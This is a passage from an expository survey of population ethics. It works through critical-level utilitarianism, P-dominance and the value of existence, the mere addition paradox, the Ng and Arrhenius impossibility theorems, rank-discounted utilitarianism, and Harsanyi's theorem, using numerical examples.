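Setting α to 0 solves both problems but brings back the repugnant conclusion. With a constant threshold of 5, a population of 1,005 people at 1 is better than ten people at 100, because the totals are 1,005 and 1,000. A higher constant only increases the number of people needed. This example contradicts the paper's theorem, which implies that any positive threshold avoids the repugnant conclusion when α = 0. Any other threshold that grows more slowly than in proportion to k also fails to avoid it.

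To meet all three conditions, the threshold has to rise by at least some fixed amount per additional person. But then adding enough people at α can cancel out a loss of any size, which is what Broome objected to.

Even a critical range meets these conditions partly by leaving some outcomes unranked. With a range from 0 to 10, adding one person at −1 is incomparable with adding two people at 1, so it isn't worse. Rabinowicz accepts that this may seem implausible and suggests that the range could instead consist of lives that are neither better nor worse for the person than never existing. Every life better than never existing would then be above the range, and every life worse than never existing would be below it, so adding lives of the first kind would always be better than adding lives of the second. But this only works if we can compare someone's life with their never existing.

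## Treating existence as a benefit

If we can compare a person's life with never existing, we can replace ∅ with a number and apply strong Pareto to all possible people. Golosov and colleagues call this P-dominance. Pérez-Nievas and colleagues say the P may stand for "population" or "potential".

Let vᵢ(X) be person i's lifetime welfare if they exist in outcome X, and the value of non-existence if they don't. X P-dominates Y if vᵢ(X) ≥ vᵢ(Y) for every possible person i, with strict inequality for at least one. An outcome is P-efficient if no other feasible outcome P-dominates it. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2012), in *Property Rights and Efficiency in OLG Models with Endogenous Fertility*, use these definitions and assume that everyone prefers being alive to not being born. We can drop that assumption by giving non-existence the value 0, the neutral level, so that a life with negative welfare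 is worse for the person than never existing.

P-dominance avoids one of the worst results of A-dominance, which ranks (11, −50) above (10, ∅). P-dominance counts nonexistence as 0, so the first person is better off in the first outcome but the second person is worse off, and neither outcome P-dominates the other. P-dominance still doesn't compare one person's welfare with another's. It only requires a neutral level on each person's own scale.

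It also implies the Pareto-plus principle, which comes from Sikora's *Is it wrong to prevent the existence of future generations?* (1978). As Sakamoto states it, adding a person above the neutral level is an improvement if it affects nobody else. So (10, 1) is better than (10, ∅), contrary to the intuition of neutrality. Leaving aside lives at exactly 0, one outcome P-dominates another if and only if we can get from the second to the first by making existing people better off, adding good lives or removing bad ones.

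### Why the cycles disappear

Here is Kuruc and colleagues' cycle again, with 0 in place of ∅.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Z | 0 | 11 | 0 |

X A-dominates Y only because A-dominance ignores person 3, who has 9 in Y and doesn't exist in X. Once person 3 counts, X no longer dominates Y. Y doesn't P-dominate Z because person 2 would lose 11, and Z doesn't P-dominate X because person 1 would lose 10.

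No other example can produce a cycle either. In a cycle of P-dominance, nobody's number could fall from one outcome to a better one, so everyone's number would have to stay constant, which is impossible because each step requires somebody to gain. Cycles remain impossible if the value of non-existence varies between people or between outcomes. Pérez-Nievas and colleagues, for example, let it depend on how well off a person's living siblings are, so that adding a child who is worse off than their siblings need not be an improvement. That version violates Pareto-plus but still has no cycles.

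### Can existence be better for a person than never existing?

Many philosophers think it makes no sense to put a number in place of ∅. Broome's argument for this, applied to a woman with a good life, goes as follows:

- Suppose her life is better for her than never existing.
- Then never existing is worse for her than her life.
- So if she had never existed, that would have been worse for her.
- But if she had never existed, there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for.

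Broome concludes that existing is never better for a person than never existing. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015) explain in *On the social and personal value of existence* that he takes "a life worth living" to mean only a life worth continuing. Others who accept the argument, such as Krister Bykvist, say that a life can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. That may explain why people are glad to be alive, but it isn't enough for P-dominance, which requires a comparison.

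Denying the comparison creates a problem for anyone who also believes that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. In *The Value of Existence*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) give an example of a choice between a future with excellent lives and one with hellish lives. Different people would exist in each future, and the choice makes no difference to anyone alive now. With invented numbers, the outcomes are (50, 90, ∅) and (50, ∅, −90). If existing can't be better or worse for a person than never existing, then neither outcome is better for anyone, so the excellent future isn't better than the hellish one. Most philosophers respond by giving up the idea that "better" requires "better for someone". P-dominance keeps that idea and still correctly ranks the excellent future higher, because the second person has 90 instead of 0 and the third has 0 instead of −90.

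One way to resist Broome's argument is to claim, as Melinda Roberts has, that a person who never exists has a welfare level of zero, so never existing can be better or worse for them than existing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find this contradictory, since she also says that such a person has no properties, and a welfare level of zero would be a property.

They object instead to the step from "never existing is worse for her" to "if she had never existed, that would have been worse for her". On their view, "better for" relates two outcomes and a person, and it can hold only if all three exist. Outcomes are abstract possibilities, which exist whether or not they come about, but a person exists only if she lives. Since the woman is in fact alive, her life can be better for her than never existing, but if she had never lived, the relation would not have held.

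Arrhenius and Rabinowicz decide which outcome is better for a person by asking what a guardian angel who cared only about her would prefer. The angel would prefer a good life for her to non-existence, and non-existence to a life of suffering. The angel can have these preferences without assigning any welfare level to non-existence.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's view leads to a strange result. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would be terrible. While they are deciding, the guardian angel would say that never existing is better for the child. If they make the right choice and don't have the child, the view implies that this is no longer true, because the child will never exist.

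Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve therefore argue that things can be better or worse for someone who never exists. If Nelson had survived Trafalgar, he might have had a son with Emma Hamilton. We can describe this son and say that he would have had a great life, and they think this is enough to make never existing worse for him. They say that in ordinary speech a person is a set of possible descriptions with the same identity, not only a concrete being. But a set of descriptions can't enjoy or suffer anything, so it's hard to see how anything could be worse for it.

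P-dominance doesn't require us to settle this. Anyone who exists in neither of the two outcomes has a value of 0 in both, so the comparison depends only on people who exist in at least one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz propose that an outcome can be better only if it would be better for someone who would exist if one of the two came about. P-dominance meets this requirement, and its ranking doesn't depend on which outcome actually occurs. The 0 is only a baseline for whether a life is better or worse than never existing, and it doesn't imply that people who never exist have any welfare.

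### No population is too large

Even if existence can be a benefit, P-dominance is a poor guide to policy. As Kuruc and colleagues point out, it can never be used to show that a population is too large if all the additional people have lives worth living. A larger population must contain at least one person who is missing from the smaller one. If every life in the larger population is good, that person has positive welfare there but is assigned 0 in the smaller population, so the smaller population can't P-dominate the larger. For instance, ten people at 100 do not P-dominate the same ten people at 1 plus an eleventh person at 1, even though each of the ten is 99 units worse off in the larger population and the only gain is one barely good life.

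A population can be too small, however. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt describe adults who can't work in old age and have no claim on their children's earnings. If children are expensive and give these adults no pleasure, the adults will have none, and there will be no workers to produce anything when they are old. If children had to give their parents part of their wages, people would have children and be better off. With invented numbers, the outcomes are (2, ∅) without children and (6, 3) with them, so the second P-dominates the first.

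### Nearly every outcome is efficient

The non-identity effect makes the problem much worse. Suppose a reform would change the status quo, (20, 20, 10, ∅), into (60, 60, ∅, 80). Everyone who lives under the reform is far better off than anyone in the status quo. But the third person would not exist, which counts as 0 instead of 10, so the reform doesn't P-dominate the status quo.

An outcome is P-efficient if every alternative leaves out at least one person whose life in that outcome is good. Since almost any policy eventually changes who is born, Kuruc and colleagues conclude that nearly every outcome is P-efficient, including very bad ones. In Clare's choice, for example, P-dominance can't rank (w, ∅, 80) above (w, 40, ∅), because the child with welfare 40 would never exist if Clare waited.

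An exception arises when the people a reform would prevent from existing would have lives worse than never existing. If the third person in the status quo were at −10, the reform would P-dominate the status quo. But this exception is little help in choosing between futures that are all at least tolerable.

Golosov and colleagues identify people by birth order, which hides the problem. If the person at 10 and the person at 80 are both the same couple's first child, they count as one person who gains 70 units, and the reform P-dominates the status quo. This makes P-dominance far more useful, but only by treating two different people as the same person.

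### People who would rather not exist

One way to assign numbers to non-existence is to use each person's own preferences, but Sakamoto objects that some people might be well off and still wish they had never existed.

Suppose person 1 would live at welfare level 90 but regards non-existence as equivalent to 95, while person 2 would live at 5 and regards non-existence as equivalent to 3. Replacing ∅ with these equivalents turns (90, ∅) into (90, 3) and (∅, 5) into (95, 5). Both people do better in the second outcome, so it P-dominates the first. By repeating such replacements, we could exchange a rich population for a poor one while counting each step as an improvement.

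How serious this is depends on what the 90 measures. Sakamoto has wealthy people in mind, and a wealthy person can have a bad life. If the 90 measures welfare, and the person wishes after careful thought not to exist, we might doubt that they are so well off. We could avoid the problem by setting the neutral level without reference to anyone's preferences. But then we would sometimes have to overrule people's judgments about their own lives, which is an odd way to apply a Pareto principle.

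Sakamoto adds that nobody knows how future people would compare their lives with non-existence. A planner could estimate an average and assign it to everyone, but that amounts to choosing an objective neutral level.

### The mere addition paradox

P-dominance ranks few outcomes, but even these rankings have surprising consequences when we combine them with a judgment about equality. Consider three populations:

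| Population | Who exists | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Mixed | The same 100 people at 11, plus 900 others at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Equal | The same 1,000 people as in Mixed, all at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

Mixed P-dominates Small, because the original people each gain 1 unit and the other 900 have good lives instead of never existing. Equal seems better than Mixed, because it contains the same people with a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality. By transitivity, Equal is better than Small, although everyone in Equal is much worse off than anyone in Small.

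We can repeat the argument, starting with 1,000 people at 3. We raise them to 3.3, add 9,000 people at 0.3, and then put all 10,000 at 0.9. Each round multiplies the population by ten and reduces the welfare level to 30% of what it was.

| Rounds | People | Welfare of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.9 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 0.27 | 27,000 |
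| 4 | 1,000,000 | 0.081 | 81,000 |

By continuing, we can get as close to the neutral level as we like. Since we could have started with lives at any level, this is the repugnant conclusion.

The argument needs only one round of changes, not a long series of small ones. Starting from 100 people at 10, we can raise them to 11 and add 999,900 people at 0.01. The average is then about 0.011, so a million people at 0.02 would have a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality.

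In Parfit's original version, the first 100 people stay at 10 when the others are added, which is why he called it "mere addition". In the version above, they also gain a unit. This makes it harder to say that the additions make no difference, because every possible person in the example does better in Mixed than in Small. The philosopher Michael Huemer calls this kind of argument the Benign Addition Proof in *In Defence of Repugnance*.

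Arrhenius and Rabinowicz derive the repugnant conclusion from a principle weaker than P-dominance. On this principle, one outcome is better than another if, whichever of the two came about, it would be better for everyone who existed. If Small is the actual outcome, Mixed is better than Small for all 100 people who exist. If Mixed is the actual outcome, it is better than Small for all 1,000. The principle therefore implies that Mixed is better than Small. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that one could treat this result as an argument for the repugnant conclusion, as a reason to doubt the weak Pareto principle, or as a reason to deny that existing can be better than never existing.

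### What each school rejects

To avoid the repugnant conclusion, one has to deny that Mixed is better than Small, deny that Equal is better than Mixed, or give up transitivity. The main schools of population ethics differ in which of these they choose.

People who rank outcomes by total welfare accept every step and the conclusion. Huemer defends this response. He argues that the case against the repugnant conclusion rests only on an intuition, which several factors may distort, and that theories designed to avoid that conclusion have even less believable consequences. Formal impossibility theorems give some support to the second claim. The paradox also has versions in which people have only a chance of existing.

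People who rank outcomes by average welfare deny that Mixed is better than Small, because the average falls from 10 to 2. So do those who use a critical-level sum with c = 5, which gives Small 500, Mixed −3,000 and Equal −2,000. Those who set c at 1 accept the first round but reject the addition of 9,000 people at 0.3 in the second.

*Population Ethics* on utilitarianism.net describes variable value theories as behaving like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. They may therefore accept the first few additions but must eventually reject one.

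All these theories imply that some additions make things worse even though they are better for everyone who would exist in either outcome. This is hard to accept if existence can be a benefit, but easier if Broome is right that it can't, because then only the original 100 people gain anything.

With a critical range from 0 to 10, Mixed is incomparable with Small. Equal is better than Mixed but also incomparable with Small, so the argument fails. This reply works particularly well against Parfit's original version, which claims only that adding the 900 people doesn't make the outcome worse. One can accept that claim, agree that Equal is better than Mixed, and still deny that Equal is better than Small. But the incomparability is harder to defend when the original people gain too.

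Comparing only people who exist in both outcomes creates a different problem. Mixed A-dominates Small because the original 100 people gain, and Small A-dominates Equal because the same people would fall from 10 to 3 in Equal. If Equal is also better than Mixed, the three judgments form a cycle, which is why Temkin took the paradox as evidence against transitivity.

Roberts (2018), in *Modal Ethics*, says that we don't yet have enough information to judge the choice between Small and Mixed, because there may be other options. If Equal is available, for example, the 900 people at 1 could have been at 3, which may count against Mixed. This makes the paradox less puzzling, but it means that Mixed could be better than Small when they are the only options and not when Equal is also available. Parfit rejected this kind of dependence when Temkin suggested it for his own cycle.

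The remaining possibility is to deny that Equal is better than Mixed. P-dominance alone doesn't imply that Equal is better, since the original people would each lose 8 units while the others would each gain 2. Anyone who refuses to compare different people's welfare can therefore accept Pareto-plus and avoid the repugnant conclusion. But they can't say that it would be better for all 1,000 people to live at 10 than for 100 to live at 11 and 900 at 1.

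## Ranking populations with a critical level and other formulas

Anyone willing to compare different people's welfare can keep strong Pareto for a fixed population and use a formula for all other comparisons. A formula gives each outcome a single value, so it can't produce a cycle. At least one step in Sakamoto's cycle of six outcomes is therefore not an improvement under the formula, even though nearly everyone is better off at each step.

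Average welfare is 3 in all six outcomes. Three of the outcomes have three people and a total welfare of 9, and the other three have two people and a total welfare of 6.

| Formula | (5, 3, 1), (3, 1, 5), (1, 5, 3) | (4, 2, ∅), (2, ∅, 4), (∅, 4, 2) | Better outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 3 | All equal |
| Total | 9 | 6 | Three people |
| Critical-level sum, c = 2 | 3 | 2 | Three people |
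| Critical-level sum, c = 3 | 0 | 0 | All equal |
| Critical-level sum, c = 4 | −3 | −2 | Two people |

If the critical level c is below 3, (5, 3, 1) is better than (4, 2, ∅), as the near-unanimity principle requires. But (3, 1, 5) is also better than (4, 2, ∅), even though the two people who exist in both are better off in (4, 2, ∅). If c is above 3, both rankings reverse. Three of the six steps therefore fail with any critical level other than 3, and all six fail with a critical level of exactly 3 or when populations are ranked by their average.

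### Axioms for adding up welfare

Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed critical-level utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by Σ(u − c) with the same c for every population. Blackorby and colleagues derive a slightly broader family of rankings from anonymity and four other conditions on a complete and transitive ranking:

- Strong Pareto.
- Continuity: for a fixed population, tiny changes in welfare don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
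- Independence: people who exist in both outcomes, with the same welfare in each, make no difference to how the outcomes compare.
- A critical level exists for at least one population.

A ranking satisfies all of these if and only if it orders outcomes by Σ[g(u) − g(c)], where g is a continuous, increasing function. If g(u) = u, this is critical-level utilitarianism. Other functions can give priority to people who are worse off. If g is the square root, for example, (5, 5) is better than (9, 1), because the square roots add up to about 4.5 in the first outcome and 4 in the second.

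Independence makes the critical level the same for every population. Suppose that adding someone at 5 to a population of one person at 8 leaves the outcome equally good. Independence lets us add two unaffected people, at 20 and 2, to both sides, so 8, 5, 20 and 2 are as good as 8, 20 and 2. The person at 8 is also unaffected, so we can remove that person from both sides. Adding someone at 5 to the people at 20 and 2 is therefore also neutral, and the same argument works for any other population.

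Ranking outcomes by average welfare violates independence. An outcome with one person at 9 has a higher average than an outcome with two people at 8. But if both outcomes also include two people who lived at 2 in the distant past, the averages become about 4.3 and 5, and the ranking reverses. A decision about how many children to have would then depend on how well people lived long ago, which is odd.

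The assumption that a critical level exists is harder to avoid than it looks. *Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions and Population Size* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 1997) gives three alternatives for a complete ranking: adding a person is always an improvement, is always a change for the worse, or switches from worse to better as that person's wellbeing rises, without ever being neutral. The first implies that adding a life of misery is an improvement, and the second that adding even the best life is a change for the worse.

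The same paper shows that income is a poor substitute for welfare here. If the ranking of incomes doesn't depend on prices, multiplying everyone's income by the same number can't change the ranking, so the critical income must rise and fall in proportion to everyone else's income. Suppose a neutral life costs 2,000 a year and the critical income is 5,000 when everyone has 20,000. If everyone has only 4,000, the critical income falls to 1,000. Adding someone with 1,500 is then an improvement, even though their life is worse than neutral.

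Welfare itself must therefore be comparable between people. Blackorby and colleagues propose fixing two points on each person's scale, 0 for a neutral life and 1 for an excellent one. A life halfway between them counts as 0.5, whoever lives it. This makes the formula usable, but only by assuming that one person's excellent life is as good as another's.

Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics: A Position-Based Axiomatic Approach*, reach an additive formula from just three conditions. They imagine a planner thinking about people not yet conceived, who counts how many will occupy each "position", such as a certain level of income and health. The ranking must be complete and transitive. It must also satisfy:

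- Union: adding the same group of people to both populations doesn't change how they compare.
- The Archimedean condition: if one group is better than another, then enough copies of the better group, added to any population, outweigh any other population with the same number of copies of the worse group.

These conditions hold if and only if we can assign a number to each position and rank populations by the sum of their members' numbers. The unit is arbitrary, but the zero is not, because adding someone at a position worth 0 leaves the outcome equally good. Rusonik and Gilboa interpret a position worth 0 as one in which the planner thinks people would be indifferent between existing and not existing. The theorem doesn't require that reading, since a planner who thinks only excellent lives improve the world can also satisfy all three conditions, with a zero far above the neutral level. So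 the theorem supports adding up welfare but is compatible with both total and critical-level utilitarianism.

Rusonik and Gilboa don't present their result as an argument for utilitarianism. They think that where utilitarian reasoning applies depends mainly on the Archimedean condition, which implies, for example, that enough raises from $1,000 to $1,100 a month can make up for a death.

One could reject the condition by saying that some goods are superior to others, so that no amount of the inferior goods can make up for losing any of the superior ones. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) object that one extra minute of opera for a single person would then outweigh lifelong intestinal pain for everyone else.

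### Choosing a critical level

The Archimedean condition also leads directly to a version of the repugnant conclusion. If adding one person at some level is better than adding nobody, then for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population at that level is better. With a critical level of 0, this is true even of lives barely worth living. A negative critical level is even worse, because adding some bad lives then counts as an improvement.

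Blackorby and colleagues find the repugnant conclusion unacceptable and recommend a positive critical level. But adding good lives below that level then makes an outcome worse. *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius 1999) gives an example with a critical level of 10. Adding ten people at 5 lowers the sum by 50, while adding one person at −10 lowers it by only 20, so the formula implies the sadistic conclusion that adding the bad life is better than adding the good ones.

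However bad and numerous the bad lives are, a large enough population with positive welfare below the critical level ranks as worse. If the critical level is 10 and we subtract it from each person's welfare before adding, a billion people at −90 have a sum of −100 billion, while 21 billion people at 5 have a sum of −105 billion.

Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, raises a less familiar problem that involves no bad lives. Suppose ten people could either remain childless, each with a welfare level of 2, or have ten children, in which case all twenty people would be at 4. With a critical level of 10, the sums are −80 and −120, so the formula ranks the childless outcome as better. Yet the parents are better off with children, the children have good lives, and everyone is equally well off.

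With a positive critical level, enough people just above it are better than any other population, which is called the weak repugnant conclusion. Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, notes that this is troubling only if the critical level is low, since there's nothing repugnant about preferring a vast number of very happy people. But a high level creates a different problem. If the level is 50, one person at 50 is better than a billion people at 49, because the first population has a sum of 0 and the second has a sum of minus one billion.

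### The Ng and Arrhenius theorems

The trouble isn't peculiar to critical levels. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proved in 1989 that no ranking can satisfy all three of these conditions:

- Mere addition: simply adding good lives never makes an outcome worse.
- Non-anti-egalitarianism: a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.
- Avoiding the repugnant conclusion.

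The proof is essentially the mere addition paradox. Many people would respond by giving up mere addition, so Arrhenius looked for a theorem that doesn't need it. His result is that no complete and transitive ranking based only on welfare satisfies all of the following:

- Dominance: if two populations have the same size, and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
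- Addition: if adding some people who are worse off than everyone else makes an outcome worse, then adding more people at even lower levels is at least as bad.
- Minimal non-extreme priority: for some number n, adding n people with excellent lives and one with a slightly bad life is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with barely good lives.
- An unequal population is never better than a perfectly equal one of the same size with a higher average.
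- The ranking avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions.

The 1999 version has a shorter proof. It replaces the addition condition and the ban on the repugnant conclusion with the requirement that some number of excellent lives is at least as good to add as any number of barely good ones, whoever else exists. It also uses a weaker equality condition, which says that if enough people are badly off, bringing everyone to the same level, slightly above where the worst-off were, is at least as good as leaving things as they are.

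To illustrate the proof, let 100 represent an excellent life, 1 to 3 a barely good life, and −1 a slightly bad life. Suppose ten excellent lives are enough to satisfy the conditions that call for "some number". If more are needed, the same argument works with larger populations.

| Population | Who exists | Why it is at least as good as the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 people at 2 | |
| 2 | 2,000 people at 3 | Everyone is better off, so it is strictly better |
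| 3 | 10 at 100 and 11 at 3 | Ten excellent lives replace 1,989 barely good ones |
| 4 | 20 at 100 and 1 at −1 | Ten excellent lives and a slightly bad one replace 11 barely good ones |
| 5 | 20 at 100 and 1,980 at 1 | Good lives replace a bad one |
| 6 | 2,000 people at 2 | It is equal, and the total is 4,000 instead of 3,980 |

Populations 1 and 6 are the same, so by transitivity population 1 is better than itself. Each of the following rankings avoids this result because exactly one step fails under it.

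| Ranking by | Step it rejects | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3 is at least as good as 2 | 1,033 against 6,000 |
| The worst-off person | 4 is at least as good as 3 | −1 against 3 |
| Average | 5 is at least as good as 4 | 1.99 against 95.2 |
| Critical-level sum, c = 10 | 5 is at least as good as 4 | −16,020 against 1,789 |
| The best-off person | 6 is at least as good as 5 | 2 against 100 |

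The 1999 version doesn't assume completeness. A critical range from 0 to 10 makes populations 4 and 5 incomparable, which also violates the conditions, because they require population 5 to be at least as good as population 4. One could weaken the conditions to require only that population 5 isn't worse. Arrhenius replies that anyone who cares only about welfare must then explain, in terms of welfare, why the populations are incomparable.

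Others would accept the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, answers them with a theorem that replaces the ban on that conclusion with a logically weaker condition. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives shorter proofs of several of Arrhenius's impossibility theorems and corrects an apparent problem in the one Arrhenius favours.

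### Giving extra people less weight

The repugnant conclusion depends on small amounts of welfare adding up without limit, so several formulas limit how much additional people can contribute. Ng multiplies average welfare by 1 + k + k² + …, with one term for each person and k between 0 and 1, so additional people matter less as the population grows. Arrhenius tests the formula with k = 0.9 and one person at welfare 100. Adding two people at welfare 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so the formula implies the sadistic conclusion.

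Theodore Sider instead gave people different weights. If all lives are good, the best-off person has a weight of 1, the second k, the third k², and so on. This satisfies mere addition but favours inequality. With k = 0.5, two people at 10 have a value of 15, while (12, 7) has a value of 15.5 despite its lower total. Sider rejected his own formula for this reason.

Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, reverse the order. In rank-discounted utilitarianism, the worst-off person has the most weight. Let u[1] be the lowest welfare level, u[2] the next lowest, and so on. The value of an outcome is

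β(u[1] − c) + β²(u[2] − c) + β³(u[3] − c) + …

where β is between 0 and 1. As in the critical-level family, we can first transform welfare with a function g.

With β = 0.5 and c = 0, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which never add up to more than 1. Any number of people at wellbeing level 1 therefore have a total value below 1, while a single person at level 100 has a value of 50. So the formula avoids the repugnant conclusion even with a critical-level parameter of 0. It also avoids the extreme result that any population of terrible lives is better than some large enough population of good lives.

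But it doesn't avoid the ordinary sadistic conclusion:

- One person at 100 has a value of 50.
- Adding one person at −1 reduces it to 24.5.
- Adding two people at 1 reduces it to 13.25.

Each new person moves the person at 100 to a rank with less weight, so adding two good lives lowers the population's value more than adding one bad life. In Arrhenius's sequence, this formula also rejects the step from population 4 to population 5. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge that it violates mere addition. They show that if g has an upper limit, the formula satisfies a weaker condition: adding some fixed number of sufficiently bad lives is never better than adding any number of good ones.

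They give up independence, except when the unaffected person is the best-off or the worst-off in both outcomes. With β = 0.5 again, (1, 9) has a value of 2.75 and (2, 6) has a value of 2.5, so (1, 9) is better. If a third person exists at 4 in both, the values become 2.625 and 2.75, and the ranking reverses. The critical level also varies with who else exists. In Sakamoto's six outcomes, the two-person outcomes have a value of 2 and the three-person outcomes 1.875, even though c is 0.

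Asheim and Zuber apply their formula to a fixed stock of goods divided equally among any number of people. Suppose there are 100 units, a neutral life requires one unit, and a life with *a* units has value 1 − 1/*a*. If we add these values, the best population is 50 people with two units each. With rank-discounting at β = 0.9, it is 21 people with almost five units each, and if we rank by the average, it is one person with everything.

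Large populations are a problem for this approach. With β = 0.9, the 44 worst-off people have more than 99% of the weight, whether there are a thousand people or ten billion. Asheim and Zuber prove that if we copy each of two populations enough times, the formula eventually ranks them the same way as a rule that gives the worst-off absolute priority. A β closer to 1 spreads the weight more widely but also makes the formula behave more like a critical-level sum.

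### A formula without either conclusion

Sakamoto shows that a ranking can avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions while satisfying anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity. It also satisfies the transfer principle, under which moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes an outcome worse, provided they don't swap ranks. Under this ranking, a population's value is the sum of two terms. The first rises with total welfare but has an upper limit. The second is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of all n welfare levels, or 0 if anyone's welfare is 0 or below.

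For example, let the first part be T/(1 + |T|), where T is total welfare. This part never reaches 1.

| Population | First part | Geometric mean | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 10 | 0.99 | 10 | 10.99 |
| A million people at 1 | Almost 1 | 1 | Almost 2 |
| One person at 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A trillion people at 100 | Almost 1 | 100 | Almost 101 |
| The same trillion and one person at 0 | Almost 1 | 0 | Almost 1 |

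Adding one neutral life to what Sakamoto calls a "galactic utopia" makes it worse than a single barely good life. No gain to the trillion others can make up for this, because the first part of the rule can't reach 1. If the extra person were at 0.001 instead of 0, the geometric mean would still be almost exactly 100. Sakamoto regards the rule as unacceptable and uses it only to show that the listed conditions are consistent. The rule avoids Arrhenius's theorem by violating minimal non-extreme priority, since one slightly bad life cancels the geometric mean.

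This fragility isn't just a quirk of the example. Sakamoto proves that if a continuous ranking avoids the sadistic conclusion, then once one person is at 0, adding more people at 0 makes no difference. Now suppose that a large enough gain to everyone else could compensate for adding the first person at 0. The repugnant conclusion then follows:

- Start with 100 people at 10, and suppose that raising them to 20 compensates for adding one person at 0.
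- Add 1,999,899 more people at 0, which changes nothing.
- Divide the total of 2,000 equally, which gives two million people 0.001 each and doesn't make the outcome worse.

Two million people at 0.002 are better still, and therefore better than the original 100 at 10. By adding enough people at 0, we can make the final level as close to 0 as we like.

A broader ban on sadism requires that if one group is better than another, adding the better group is better than adding the worse one, whoever else exists, and that adding equally good groups is equally good. Sakamoto proves that this is equivalent to independence. If there is also a critical level for some population, and equality has some value, the weak repugnant conclusion follows. Without a critical level, the conclusion can be avoided by ranking every smaller population above every larger one, but this is absurd because one person in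 agony would then be better than two people with wonderful lives.

### Adding an unaffected population

The standard definition of the repugnant conclusion compares two populations on their own, which is why ranking populations by average welfare appears to avoid it. Spears and Budolfson (2021) object in *Repugnant conclusions* that real choices always leave some people unaffected, at least those who have already died. They therefore extend the definition to include choices about which group to add to an existing population.

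Suppose 1,000 people are at −10 whatever we do. We can add ten people at 100 or 10,000 people at 1.

| Added to 1,000 people at −10 | Change in total | New average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 | +1,000 | −8.9 |
| 10,000 people at 1 | +10,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 people at 0 | 0 | −0.9 |

The average is higher with 10,000 people at 1 than with ten people at 100. It is higher even with 10,000 people at 0, although total utilitarianism favours the ten people at 100. So ranking by the average sometimes has a more repugnant result than total utilitarianism. Ng's formula has the same problem, because it behaves like the average when the population is large.

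The general argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Budolfson and Spears use the equally distributed equivalent of a population, the welfare level that would make the population just as good if everyone had it. On many views, adding enough people at one level brings the equivalent as close to that level as we like. For any given number of excellent lives, we can then choose a background population so large and miserable that adding those lives barely raises its equivalent. If we instead add enough barely good lives to the same background, the equivalent rises close to their level, even if we also add some lives of suffering.

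Budolfson and Spears conclude that avoiding the repugnant conclusion can't be a requirement on a theory, because no plausible theory meets it. They include critical-level views in this claim, but for these views the added lives have to be barely above the critical level. Unaffected people cancel out of the comparison, so with a critical level of 10, each added person at 1 always lowers the sum by 9. Sakamoto's point about the weak repugnant conclusion also applies here. If the critical level is high, the trade involves a huge number of very good lives and may not be repugnant at all.

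The general argument doesn't apply to rank-discounting, because most of the weight stays with the worst-off however many people we add above them. Budolfson and Spears reply that views of this kind have repugnant implications even when nobody is added. Suppose β = 0.5, twenty people have welfare 1, and everyone else has welfare 100. Raising the twenty by 0.001 each would justify lowering everyone else to 2, even if there are billions of them.

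The argument shows that ranking by the average doesn't avoid the repugnant conclusion. It is less convincing as a reason to stop caring about that conclusion, since a trade that occurs only against a miserable background may be less serious than one that occurs everywhere. If the unaffected people average anywhere between 1 and 100, adding people at 1 lowers the average and adding people at 100 raises it. Under total utilitarianism, adding enough people at 1 is better than adding any given number at 100, whatever the background. Spears and Budolfson answer that people unaffected by a choice can't make it less repugnant. But someone who ranks outcomes by the average already rejects this, because on that ranking the welfare of unaffected people helps determine whether a new life makes things better or worse.

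## Pareto judgments when existence is a matter of chance

Most of the comparisons so far have been between outcomes that are certain. Real policies have uncertain results, and it is often uncertain whether a particular person will ever live. A person's prospect under a policy is the set of welfare levels they might have, with the probability of each. Ex ante Pareto is the principle that one policy is better than another if it gives someone a better prospect and nobody a worse one ("ex ante" means before we know how things turn out). Under the same principle, two policies are equally good if everyone's prospects are equally good under both.

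### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that ex ante Pareto has strong implications for a fixed population. He assumed that each person ranks prospects by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, and that society also ranks policies by an expected value. He proved that if society respects ex ante Pareto, the value of an outcome must be a weighted sum of people's utilities. Anonymity then makes the weights equal.

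A coin toss shows why.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | (10, 10) | (0, 0) |
| Apart | (10, 0) | (0, 10) |

Both people have an even chance of 10 or 0 under either policy, so the policies are equally good. If V is the value of an outcome, then V(10, 10) + V(0, 0) = V(10, 0) + V(0, 10). Rearranging gives V(10, 10) − V(0, 10) = V(10, 0) − V(0, 0). Raising the first person from 0 to 10 therefore adds the same value whether the second person has 10 or 0. The same holds for any levels, so V must be a sum of terms, one for each person.

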